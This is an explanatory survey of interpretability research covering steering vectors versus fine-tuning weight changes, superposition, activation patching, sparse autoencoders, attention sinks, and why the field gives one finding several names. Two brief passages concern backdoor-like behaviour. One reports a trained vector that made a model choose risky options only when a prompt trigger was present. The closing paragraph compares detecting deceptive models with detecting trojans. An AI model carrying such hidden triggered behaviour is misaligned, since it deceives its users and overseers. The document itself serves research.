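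$$c = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_w h_\ell(x;w)\,\delta\right],$$

for the same reason that the mean difference is optimal in Im and Li's theorem.

A single linear layer shows what the average loses. Suppose the layer turns $h$ into $Wh$, and fine-tuning changes $W$ by $uv^\top$, with $v = (1,0)$. The shift is

$$(W + uv^\top)h - Wh = u\,(v \cdot h),$$

so it always points along $u$, and its strength is the first coordinate of $h$. The inputs $(1,0)$, $(1,3)$ and $(2,0)$ are shifted by $u$, $u$ and $2u$. Their mean is $4u/3$, which is too large for the first two inputs, too small for the third and exactly right for none. The average squared error is still only $\tfrac{2}{9}\lVert u\rVert^2$, compared with $2\lVert u\rVert^2$ for no steering at all.

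The fixed steering vector can be a much worse match for the weight change on other inputs. For $(0,3)$, the weight change does not affect the output, but steering moves it by $4u/3$. For $(-1,0)$, the two move the output in opposite directions.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write both interventions as changes to one layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$:

$$h_{i+1} = (W + m_1\Delta W)\,h_i + (b + m_2\Delta b).$$

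The weight change contributes $\Delta W h_i$, which depends on the input, while a steering vector is a constant change to the bias. Adding a steering vector to a layer's output is therefore equivalent to a parameter edit, but most parameter edits have no equivalent steering vector. In experiments on two models, both kinds of intervention produced similar curves as their strength increased. Preference for the target concept rose roughly linearly, then levelled off, while the models wrote coherent, relevant text best near zero strength. The similarity is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since any intervention that pushes activations far outside their normal range would probably damage the text.

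Under the approximation, adding two weight-space task vectors should also add their shifts. Evidence for this predates the 2026 papers. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that the activations of a model with two such vectors added can be approximated by combining the activations of two models with one vector each.

### When a fixed vector is enough

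A fixed vector should work well if fine-tuning shifts most inputs in about the same way. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* describes a case close to this. The researchers fine-tuned one layer of Gemma 3 12B with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small matrix to add to them. They measured the shift at 40 tokens, half from training data and half from a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The shifts lay almost along a single line, although the trained matrix had rank 64 and could have used many directions. But the researchers compared absolute cosine similarities, so the shifts may have differed in sign as well as strength.

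Averaging the activation shifts into a fixed vector reproduced part of the effect of fine-tuning. Vectors trained directly did as well as LoRA or better on most tasks. One of them made the model choose risky options only when the prompt contained a trigger. The vector was the same with and without the trigger, so the later layers must have made its effect depend on the prompt.

Even when a weight change always shifts activations along the same direction, steering with that direction does not always reproduce its effect. A rank-one LoRA matrix has the form $uv^\top$, so its shifts always lie along $u$. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), such matrices recovered 73 to 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, but steering with their directions gave inconclusive results. Steering had noticeable effects only at more than 50 times the normal size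 of the activations, and the model then tended to produce the word *Wait*. This may be because the strength $v \cdot h$ changes from token to token, and a constant vector loses that information.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, compared the mean shift with an ordinary steering vector. They took a single gradient step on true-or-false statements in Qwen2.5-0.5B and averaged the resulting activation shift at each layer. They built the steering vector by contrastive activation addition from 80 labelled pairs. The cosine similarity between the two peaked at 0.58 in the late layers. This is far above chance, though about two thirds of each vector's squared length is at right angles to the other. With a step ten times larger, the similarity fell sharply, as expected when a first-order approximation stops being accurate.

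Adding the mean shift to the unmodified model raised its accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, about as much as the steering vector did. This gain is less impressive because a random direction raised accuracy by 5.7 points in a related experiment on the same model and benchmark.

### Conditions for matching fine-tuning

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out where an activation change has to go to imitate a weight change. Consider a plain MLP, $y = W_2\,\phi(W_1h)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and let $a = W_1h$. To first order, changing the input by $\Delta h$ changes the output by

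$$W_2\left[\phi'(a) \odot W_1\Delta h\right],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Changing the weights changes the output by

$$\Delta W_2\,\phi(a) + W_2\left[\phi'(a) \odot \Delta W_1 h\right].$$

The bracketed terms agree if $W_1\Delta h = \Delta W_1h$, which requires $\Delta h$ to depend on $h$. The term with $\Delta W_2$ has no counterpart in the first expression, so Adila and colleagues conclude that the activation change should come after the MLP. They add this change to the residual stream at the end of each layer, where it can also reproduce the effects of changes to attention.

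Their method trains two small matrices $A$ and $B$ for each layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + BAh.$$

Across six benchmarks, the method's average accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, and it trained only 0.04% as many parameters. $BAh$ depends on the input, just as the effect of a weight change does, so this is not a result about steering vectors, even though Adila and colleagues call the method steering.

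They also trained a version with one fixed vector per layer and a rank-one version that adds $u(v \cdot h)$. The table gives the average shortfall from full fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Model | Fixed vector | Rank-one version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Letting the strength vary with the input helped in three of the four models. The fixed vectors still came fairly close, but they were trained on each task by gradient descent, so the result may not extend to vectors computed from contrasting prompts.

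Even an activation method that depends on the input isn't equivalent to fine-tuning in general. A layer's output is roughly $x + F(x)$, where $x$ is its input and $F(x)$ is what the layer adds. Changing the output weights of $F$ alters only $F(x)$, while an intervention at the end of the layer acts on the sum. When Adila and colleagues trained weight changes and an activation intervention together, the two tended to learn the same changes. Forcing their outputs to be orthogonal prevented this, and the combination then matched or beat full fine-tuning in seven of nine tests.

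### First-order steering

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, used the mean shift to turn weight-space task vectors into steering vectors, and derived bounds for two sources of error. The first is curvature. If $s$ is the multiplier on one weight-space vector, the remainder $r$ that the first-order approximation leaves out satisfies

$$\lVert r(s) \rVert \le \frac{s^2}{2}\sum_i \sup \left|\frac{\partial^2 h_i}{\partial s^2}\right|,$$

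where the supremum (the largest value) is over multipliers between 0 and $s$. Doubling the multiplier can therefore quadruple the bound.

The second error comes from using one average for every input. Its mean square is at most $L^2Q^2/2$, where $L$ is the largest distance between two inputs in the data and $Q$ is an upper limit on how fast the shift changes with the input. In the linear example, $L^2 = 10$ and $Q = \lVert u\rVert$, so the bound is $5\lVert u\rVert^2$. The actual mean squared error was $\tfrac{2}{9}\lVert u\rVert^2$, and even without steering it was only $2\lVert u\rVert^2$. The bound is loose here because the inputs differ mostly in their second coordinate, which the weight change ignores. The bound shows which quantities are worth reducing, but a researcher could not use it to show that steering is better than doing nothing.

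Kunda and colleagues trained LoRA matrices for three writing styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language) in three models. They steered at a single layer and measured how often outputs had the requested style, alone or in combination with others. First-order steering averaged 42.6%, compared with 27.4% for contrastive activation addition and 30.3% for the best existing method they tested. A modified way of combining the matrices, designed to reduce both errors, raised the average to 46.4%.

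Adding the weight changes themselves worked much better. The table compares the two approaches with the same LoRA matrices, at all layers.

| Model | Adding the weight changes | First-order steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 89.4% | 76.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.7% | 32.6% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 68.5% | 33.7% |

Analogies account for much of the gap. Mistral used analogies in 77.5% of the outputs that called for them with the weight changes, but in only 0.3% with steering. Its use of bullet points fell less, from 91.2% to 64.1%. An analogy has to suit the question, so it may depend more on shifts that vary with the input, although Qwen still used analogies in 69.8% of cases with fixed vectors. Errors may also build up across layers, because each vector is an average for the unmodified model, and steering at one layer changes the next layer's input.

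### Which vectors the relation connects

Working out the relation has shown researchers how to reuse fine-tuned models as sources of steering vectors, and given them reasons to expect some of the conversions to fail. But the relation connects weight-space task vectors more directly to steering vectors than to Hendel's task vectors. The mean shift, like most steering vectors, is a difference between activations, while Hendel's vector is a complete activation that includes whatever the model would have computed without the examples. A closer counterpart to the mean shift would be the activation at the last arrow with examples minus the activation there without them.

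In-context learning may be a more direct link. Adila and colleagues cite several papers that interpret it as an implicit weight change, one of which suggests that the change has rank one. If this interpretation is right, researchers could compare a prompt of examples with a fine-tuning run by the shifts each causes on the same queries.

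## Other findings that have several names

As with activation vectors, interpretability researchers have several names for neurons that respond to unrelated things, for the experiment of swapping an activation between two runs, for a method of splitting activations into simpler parts, and for a few numbers inside transformers that are thousands of times larger than the rest. Some of these names are synonyms, but others refer separately to an observation, its suspected cause and a remedy.

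### Entanglement, polysemanticity and superposition

One neuron in an image model might respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers have described this kind of mixing in different terms. Neuroscientists speak of distributed codes, in which many neurons together represent an object and each neuron helps represent many objects. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) credits Geoffrey Hinton with arguing in 1981 that a network's representations need not line up with its individual neurons. In 2012 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called such representations entangled, and a large literature on disentangling them followed. Chris Olah and colleagues described mixed neurons in an image model in 2017 and called them polysemantic in 2020.

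Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used "superposition" in 2016 to describe the vectors of words with several meanings. Elhage and colleagues gave the word its current sense in their 2022 paper *Toy Models of Superposition*, where it means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

In 2023 the AI researcher Stephen Casper argued that these vocabularies largely coincide, and that AI safety researchers had renamed a problem that others had studied for years under the name "entanglement". His best evidence was a method that Elhage and colleagues used in 2022. They trained a model with an activation function that makes the neurons in a layer compete, so that each would respond to fewer things. Casper pointed out that competition between neurons was an old remedy for entanglement, and that even AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, used a form of it. He also complained that the 2017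 and 2020 papers on polysemantic neurons barely discussed the entanglement literature, though he found later work more thorough. *Toy Models* acknowledges that feature superposition "isn't a novel idea" and relates it to distributed codes and to compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering sparse signals.

The reply to Casper is that superposition is a narrower claim than entanglement. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents two features along the directions

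$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(1,1) \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}(1,-1).$$

Each neuron responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic and the representation is entangled. But there is no superposition, because two features fit into two dimensions, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates them completely.

Now suppose the same two neurons represent three features, at angles of 120 degrees:

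$$d_1 = (1,0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

No rotation can give each feature its own neuron. If only the first feature is active, the activation is $(1,0)$, and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero, as many networks do, recovers the correct values. If the first two features are active together, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature looks half as strong as it is. If all three are active, the vectors sum to zero. Superposition therefore depends on features being sparse, meaning that few are active at once, while entanglement does not.

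Olah (2023) draws a related distinction in *Distributed Representations*, using coloured shapes that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe introduced in 1989. Four colours and four shapes make 16 possible objects. A network could use eight neurons, one for each colour and one for each shape, so that a green square activates two of them. It could instead use four neurons and give each object an arbitrary on-off pattern. People call both codes distributed, but a later layer can easily read "green" only from the first. In the second, for most colours, no weighted sum of the neurons picks out the colour. Olah calls the first strategy composition and the second superposition.

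He argues that the two compete for the same space. Ten on-off neurons have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ patterns. If features can occur in any combination, that is enough for only ten features. If at most two can occur at once, 44 features produce

$$1 + 44 + \frac{44 \times 43}{2} = 991$$

combinations, which would fit. If exactly one occurs at a time, there is room for 1,024. A researcher who attributes both easy generalisation and enormous capacity to "distributed representations" is therefore combining advantages that trade off against each other. Olah doesn't mention Casper, and he makes no claim of novelty; he expects that someone has drawn the distinction before and asks readers for references.

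"Entanglement" and "polysemanticity" are near-synonyms, although the first usually describes a whole representation and the second a single neuron. Superposition is a possible cause of both. A researcher who treats all three as synonyms might mistakenly try to separate superposed features with principal component analysis, which cannot return more directions than there are dimensions. Sharkey and colleagues give this limit as a key reason why researchers turned to other methods. They also write that nobody yet knows whether the superposition hypothesis is true or merely useful, so calling every polysemantic neuron a case of superposition would present a hypothesis as an observation. Their review, which Casper co-authored, uses "polysemantic" and "superposition" as standard terms.

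Casper was right about the missing citations and the repeated remedy, but the two literatures have only partly merged. As he acknowledged, most papers on entanglement study autoencoders (networks trained to reproduce their input), whereas Olah's group started with image classifiers and moved on to language models.

### One swap in two vocabularies

Two groups applied activation patching to language models in 2020 under different names. Jesse Vig and colleagues used it to trace gender bias through a transformer and called their approach causal mediation analysis, a term from statistics for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Atticus Geiger and colleagues called it an interchange intervention and used it to study how BERT, an early Google model, handles lexical entailment, such as the fact that a dog is an animal.

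Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in a 2022 paper, from which many researchers learned of the technique. They added random noise to the representation of part of a prompt, then restored single activations from the clean run to see which brought back the right answer. Saphra and Wiegreffe report in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that Neel Nanda, in his popular guide to the field, attributed activation patching to Meng's group, although both of the 2020 papers had already used it. Nanda also classified activation patching as mechanistic interpretability but Meng's paper as something else.

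The same intervention on a network that adds three numbers can be described in either of the two vocabularies of 2020. Suppose a researcher suspects that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the result in a component $Z$, and then adds the third. She runs it on $(1,2,3)$ but replaces the value of $Z$ with its value from a run on $(4,5,6)$. The network now outputs 12, which is $4+5+3$.

In the vocabulary of mediation analysis, the inputs are $x = (1,2,3)$ and $x' = (4,5,6)$, and $Z$ is a mediator. If $Y(x, Z(x'))$ is the output on $x$ with the mediator's value from $x'$, the indirect effect is

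$$Y(x, Z(x')) - Y(x, Z(x)) = 12 - 6 = 6.$$

In the vocabulary of interchange interventions, $(1,2,3)$ is the base input $b$ and $(4,5,6)$ is the source input $s$. The researcher makes the same swap in her hypothetical algorithm, replacing the intermediate sum $S(b) = 3$ with $S(s) = 9$. The algorithm then gives $9 + 3 = 12$, and she checks whether the network agrees:

$$Y_{\text{network}}(b, Z(s)) = Y_{\text{algorithm}}(b, S(s)).$$

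The share of input pairs for which this holds is called interchange intervention accuracy.

| | Causal mediation analysis | Interchange intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Run that the researcher changes | Input $x$ | Base input |
| Run that supplies the activation | Input $x'$ | Source input |
| Component swapped | Mediator | Part of the network matched to a variable in an algorithm |
| Measurement | Size of the change in the output | Agreement with the algorithm's prediction |

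Both measurements use the same swap, but they can favour different components. If $Z$ had contained the complete answer instead of the intermediate sum, the network would have output 15, giving an indirect effect of 9, larger than before. The algorithm would still have predicted 12, so the interchange test would have rejected the hypothesis. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) makes the same distinction, noting that interchange interventions assign a meaning to the component and use it to predict how the output should change.

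### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, offer a theory that covers both vocabularies. They treat a network $\mathcal{L}$ and a simpler algorithm $\mathcal{H}$ as causal models, sets of variables in which each value depends on others. One map, $\tau$, translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and another, $\omega$, translates interventions. The algorithm faithfully simplifies the network if, for every intervention $i$ in a chosen set,

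$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_i) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)},$$

where the subscript means the state that results from the intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. In the example, $\omega$ turns "replace the value of $Z$" into "replace the intermediate sum", and the equation holds if both models output 12.

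Mediation analysis then becomes a special case with three variables: an input, a mediator and an output. If the only route from input to output runs through the mediator, the indirect effect equals the total effect. Geiger and colleagues write the total, direct and indirect effects as interchange interventions, and they propose using "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms. The theory also covers causal scrubbing, a 2022 method that swaps activations between inputs that agree on the relevant variable. This swap, which the method's inventors called a resampling ablation, is an interchange intervention for which the hypothesis being tested predicts no change.

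Their proposal would work for the basic swap, but "activation patching" also has several meanings. Geiger and colleagues point out that some papers use it only for values taken from another run, others include setting activations to zero or to an average, and one extends it to arbitrary transformations. Causal tracing is also hard to classify. Geiger and colleagues list it among ablations because it adds noise, but restoring a clean activation in the noisy run is an ordinary swap.

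Methods covered by the same formalism can still differ. The theory also covers sparse autoencoders, activation steering and LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a network's inputs and outputs. Geiger and colleagues emphasise that LIME alone reveals nothing meaningful about what happens between those inputs and outputs.

Joining the literatures has nevertheless produced a new result about patching. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) rederived activation patching from mediation analysis and found that the indirect effect it measures includes interactions with other components. Suppose a network outputs 1 only if two components are both on, and both are off in the base run and on in the source run. Copying one component's source value into the base run changes nothing, so the component looks irrelevant. Copying its base value into the source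 run lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the same component looks responsible for the whole effect. If either component were enough by itself, patching each one separately into the base run would appear to produce the whole effect, and the two effects would add up to twice the total.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues showed such failures in a well-studied group of GPT-2 attention heads that identify the recipient in sentences like *Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to*. Heads whose importance depended on other heads either went undetected or looked too important. Ranking components one at a time can therefore miss mechanisms that only a search over combinations would find. Todd and colleagues used such a ranking to choose the heads for function vectors, with a score called causal indirect effect, a term from mediation analysis.

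Even so, the vocabularies have remained partly separate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) presents causal abstraction and mediation analysis as two strands of research, and groups activation patching, path patching and causal tracing with mediation analysis.

### Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders

If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, one way to recover them is to find a large set of directions such that each activation is a sum of only a few. Researchers applied this idea to word vectors years before they applied it to language models. In 2015 Manaal Faruqui and colleagues converted word vectors into longer ones with mostly zero entries, partly to make the entries easier to interpret. In 2016 Arora and colleagues applied sparse coding to word vectors and recovered separate directions for the different meanings superposed in a word's vector. Subramanian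 and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors in 2018.

In 2023 a group at Anthropic and another led by Hoagy Cunningham trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of language models. The two projects were closely related but used different names. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) include a note called "Attacking Superposition with Dictionary Learning", while Cunningham's group put "sparse autoencoders" in the title of its paper. Sharkey and colleagues use "sparse dictionary learning" for the whole family of methods, which also includes transcoders, networks trained to predict the activations of the next layer. They report that many researchers now call the learned directions "latents" because "feature" has come to mean several things.

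The mathematics is nearly the same throughout. In a standard version of sparse coding, a researcher looks for a matrix $D$ of directions and a list of coefficients $a_i$ for each vector $x_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - Da_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a_i \rVert_1.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, while the second penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which pushes most of them to zero. Geiger and colleagues write the objective for a sparse autoencoder as

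$$\sum_i \lVert f_{\text{dec}}(f_{\text{enc}}(x_i)) - x_i \rVert + \lambda \lVert f_{\text{enc}}(x_i) \rVert_1.$$

Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders differ mainly in how they compute the coefficients. Sparse coding solves an optimisation problem for each vector, while a sparse autoencoder uses a small network, the encoder, to compute them in one pass. This is much faster for billions of activations, but it can be less accurate. In the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees, if the first two features are active with strength 1, a search over non-negative coefficients with a small penalty finds the right answer, $(1,1,0)$. An encoder that takes dot products and sets negative values to zero gives $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$. Rescaling can correct this case, but then a feature that is active alone comes out twice as strong as it should be. No choice of weights for a one-layer encoder of this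 kind gives the right coefficients both for each feature alone and for every pair.

The data differ more than the method. A word vector is the same wherever the word occurs, while a language model computes a new activation for each occurrence based on the preceding text. A direction found in activations can therefore represent something about the context, and a researcher can add it to the activations while the model runs to test its effect. The results on word vectors gave good reason to try sparse coding on language models, but little evidence about what it would find.

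"Sparse coding" is best treated as the name for a general method, and "sparse autoencoder" as the name for a fast approximation to it. Saphra and Wiegreffe connect earlier and later work by listing papers from 2018 onwards on sparse encoding, which they describe as a longstanding interest in language processing. Their list helps readers find earlier work, but Geiger's equations are a stronger link because they show exactly where the methods agree.

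### Massive activations, attention sinks and registers

Separate groups of engineers and interpretability researchers found four related oddities in transformers:

| Name | Early source | What researchers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier dimensions | Kovaleva and colleagues, 2021 | A few positions in a model's vectors hold unusually large values |
| Attention sinks | Xiao and colleagues, 2023 | Many heads put much of their attention on the first token, whatever it is |
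| Register tokens | Darcet and colleagues, 2023 | Extra tokens stop an image model from producing very large vectors in blank areas |
| Massive activations | Mingjie Sun and colleagues, 2024 | A few numbers, mostly at the first token, are thousands of times larger than typical ones |

The groups mostly had different practical aims. Large outliers make it harder to store a model's numbers at low precision, so one influential method keeps the outlier dimensions at higher precision and compresses the rest. Xiao and colleagues wanted models to process very long texts, and found that keeping the first few tokens in memory allowed this. In image models, large vectors in uninformative patches interfered with tasks that need a prediction for every part of the image.

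Mingjie Sun and colleagues connected the literatures on language models by finding that massive activations occur at the same tokens as attention sinks. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), they also found that the large values act as a fixed bias in attention, and that models given explicit bias parameters never develop them. In 2025 Queipo-de Llano and colleagues linked both phenomena to compression valleys, which are stretches of middle layers where representations collapse into few dimensions. They called sinks and valleys "two sides of the same coin" and argued that massive activations drive the valleys.

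Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how a massive activation usually leads to a sink. The first token can attend only to itself, so an early attention layer does much the same thing to it in every text. This steers its vector $h$ towards a particular direction $s$. An early MLP then adds an amount close to

$$\lambda (s \cdot h)^2$$

to a few dimensions, where $\lambda$ is very large. Doubling the alignment with $s$ quadruples the output, so the first token gets enormous values and most others don't. In the seven models tested, more than 98% of vocabulary items had this effect when placed first.

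Most current models also rescale every vector to a standard length before each attention module. Suppose two tokens have the vectors $(3000, 2, -1, 3)$ and $(3000, -5, 4, 1)$. When rescaled to length 2, both become almost exactly $(2,0,0,0)$. The two tokens' keys are therefore nearly identical in every text, and a head can learn queries that match them. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, these tokens also have small value vectors, so a head that attends to them adds very little to the residual stream and is in effect switched off.

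Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs to test whether sinks can occur without massive activations. The sink ratio below is roughly the share of attention heads that act as sinks. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Design | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra rescaling after each module | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
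| Rescaling replaced by a bounded function of each number | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Learned gate on each attention head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| Training loss only on tokens 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

Changing the rescaling nearly removed the massive activations but left the sinks in place. Training only on predictions late in a text made sinks much rarer, while the largest activation grew tenfold. Each can therefore occur without much of the other, and the two results together are stronger evidence against a single name than either would be alone. The gate removed both the sinks and the massive activations. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks are a learned way to turn heads off, which a model no longer needs if it has a gate that does this.

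Other papers seem to disagree. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that sinks result from massive activations, which arise in one layer, and reports that sinks consistently appear in the layers after it. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appeared two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. Based on experiments that held the three largest dimensions at zero or at their median, it concludes that the causal direction depends on the architecture.

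Much of the disagreement arises because researchers are asking different questions. In a model trained in the standard way, massive activations may well cause the sinks, and removing them after training could disrupt attention. A model trained without them can learn to form sinks another way, as happened in Sun's experiments. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes another modification, V-scale, which weakens the training signal to the value vectors and suppresses massive activations while sinks persist. Massive activations are therefore a common cause of sinks but not a necessary one.

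The other two names are further from being synonyms. A register token is a remedy for the large vectors in an image model's blank patches. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) explains that registers give the model dedicated places for computation it would otherwise do in those patches, and that the large vectors there then disappear. The result with explicit bias parameters in language models is similar, but this doesn't prove that the large vectors do the same job in both kinds of model.

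"Outlier dimension" is the broadest term, and some outlier dimensions are clearly not massive activations. Researchers have found outlier dimensions in the last layer that make frequent words more likely, whereas Sun and colleagues found that late layers cancel massive activations before the output. The survey makes this harder to follow by calling massive activations "activation outliers" and attention sinks "attention outliers".

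*Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) introduces a new term in a better way, by measuring how much the direction it describes, which persists in the residual stream, overlaps with the last layer's known outliers. The 20 largest outlier dimensions accounted for 10 to 23% of the direction's squared length, compared with 0.8% expected by chance, but the direction's own largest dimensions were mostly different ones. The direction is therefore related to the outliers but distinct from them.

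### What the joined cases had in common

The literatures were most closely connected where researchers from both sides could examine the same object inside a model. Vig's mediator and Geiger's interchanged component could be the same activation, and researchers studying attention sinks and massive activations could look at the same first token. Researchers studying entanglement had less in common with those studying superposition because they mostly worked on different kinds of network.

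In both of the better-connected cases, researchers also stated the relation precisely enough that it could have been shown to be wrong. Geiger and colleagues did this with definitions, which supported merging two names. Sun and colleagues did it with experiments that could have shown that sinks disappear along with massive activations, and the results supported keeping those two names separate. Similar behaviour had suggested a connection in each case, but it was not enough to determine whether the names should be merged.

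## Why the same finding gets named more than once

The best-documented reason for duplicate names in interpretability is that two communities studied language models for several years with little contact. There is much less evidence for other causes, such as conference rules and the appeal of a memorable name.

### Two communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace one community to natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies software for human language. By 2016, NLP researchers were publishing analyses of how neural networks represent grammar. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which immediately became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. In 2020 the ACL gave interpretability its own conference track. NLP researchers trained classifiers on activations to see what information the activations contained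 (probing), studied attention patterns, and looked for neurons that represent particular concepts.

The other community began with image models. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020. He later said he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits, groups of components that together perform a computation, from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classification. Saliency methods dominated interpretability at the time because images dominated machine learning. Saphra found that over three times as many papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference.

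Olah's approach was new among people who studied image models. In 2021 he and his colleagues, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the group's goals and methods there directly continued what NLP researchers were already doing. Few people on either side were in a position to notice this, because until mid-2023 mechanistic researchers mostly shared their work on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, on Discord and Slack servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Some people concerned about AI safety argued against publishing the work, for fear of advancing dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know the community existed, and mechanistic researchers may have assumed that NLP researchers were absent from the forums because they weren't interested.

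Newcomers also missed earlier work because popular guides to the field often begin their coverage of language models in 2021 or 2022. A student who relied on one would miss both of the 2020 papers that applied activation patching to language models, and most of the work on probing.

When mechanistic researchers began to publish at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained in public. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, called Zou's work on representation engineering important but wrote that it did not engage with about five years of research on the same topics. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". In 2024 Tim Davidson described watching mechanistic researchers rediscover curved structures in activations that others had already studied.

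These complaints don't establish how common the omissions were. Saphra and Wiegreffe also belong to the field they describe, and they assign papers to a community by the authors' backgrounds and professional networks, which leaves room for judgment. Publication dates and venues are easier to check, and they are enough to explain how two groups could miss each other's work.

Database searches are further evidence that relevant papers can be hard to find because of the names they use and where they appear. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found only 23 publications from 2024. "Interpretable machine learning" returned 960. They explain that many researchers who do relevant work may not know the label, and that the database doesn't list blog and forum posts. Searching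 for "mechanistic interpretability" alone also returned irrelevant papers, because biologists, physicists and engineers study mechanisms too.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of the field's own name, "mechanistic interpretability". Two depend on the methods used and two on who does the work. The table applies all four to two kinds of work by NLP researchers: a classifier that detects grammatical information in activations, and the 2020 study in which Vig and colleagues patched activations to trace gender bias.

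| Meaning | What counts as mechanistic | Grammar classifier | Vig's patching study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Finding causal mechanisms inside a model | No | Yes |
| Broad technical | Describing a model's internals in any way | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Work from the mechanistic community | No | No |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models | Yes | Yes |

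Some researchers want an even stricter technical meaning that requires a complete causal path from input to output, which would exclude much of the field's early work. An explanation based on induction heads, for example, would also have to cover how the model detects a repeated pattern and how it produces the final prediction.

The cultural meanings help explain why Nanda's 2022 guide counted activation patching as mechanistic but did not count Meng's paper. Nanda avoided a strict technical definition and wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. By then a technical boundary was hard to draw because mechanistic researchers had adopted probing. They later took up the kind of gradient-based methods that Olah's term was meant to exclude.

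Duplication is harder to see when a paper's label depends on who wrote it. Two papers can describe the same experiment, but if only one is labeled "mechanistic," a reader who looks only for that label will miss the other.

### Advice to start before reading

Casper wrote in 2023 that he had often heard people doing interpretability in the AI safety community tell junior researchers to start projects rather than spend much time reading the literature. He thought this advice was likely to make the community insular. To show how much work existed outside it, he cited a survey of interpretability that he had co-written. Of the survey's 21 subsections on methods and related topics, one was about circuits, and only four drew heavily on work from the safety community.

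What he heard in conversation is hard to verify, but published guides contain similar advice. Nanda and Smith tell readers who have the prerequisites to "just jump in", and recommend writing code rather than mastering every useful skill first. A widely used reading list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, is meant for people with limited time and is explicitly not a comprehensive literature review.

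There are good reasons to advise beginners to start experiments before reading widely. Experiments on a model's activations give quick feedback, and a beginner with a project has a better idea of which papers matter. Advice from 2025 still follows this reasoning and tells beginners to read more when they notice gaps. But beginners don't notice when they are missing a name. A student who has never heard of "interchange intervention" can finish a project on activation patching without any sign that something is missing. The advice is therefore a plausible cause of duplicate names, but its effect is undocumented, because no study has compared researchers who read first with researchers who didn't.

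Casper also accused the community of reinventing or renaming several existing ideas, and readers disputed some of his examples. He argued that finding circuits requires something much like program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to fit a specification. One reader thought it reasonable to recommend the program synthesis literature but "far too strong" to call this renaming. Casper also argued that detecting deceptive models is almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger. Another reader objected that deception depends on how a model reasons and need not produce the sharp change in behaviour that trojan detectors look for.

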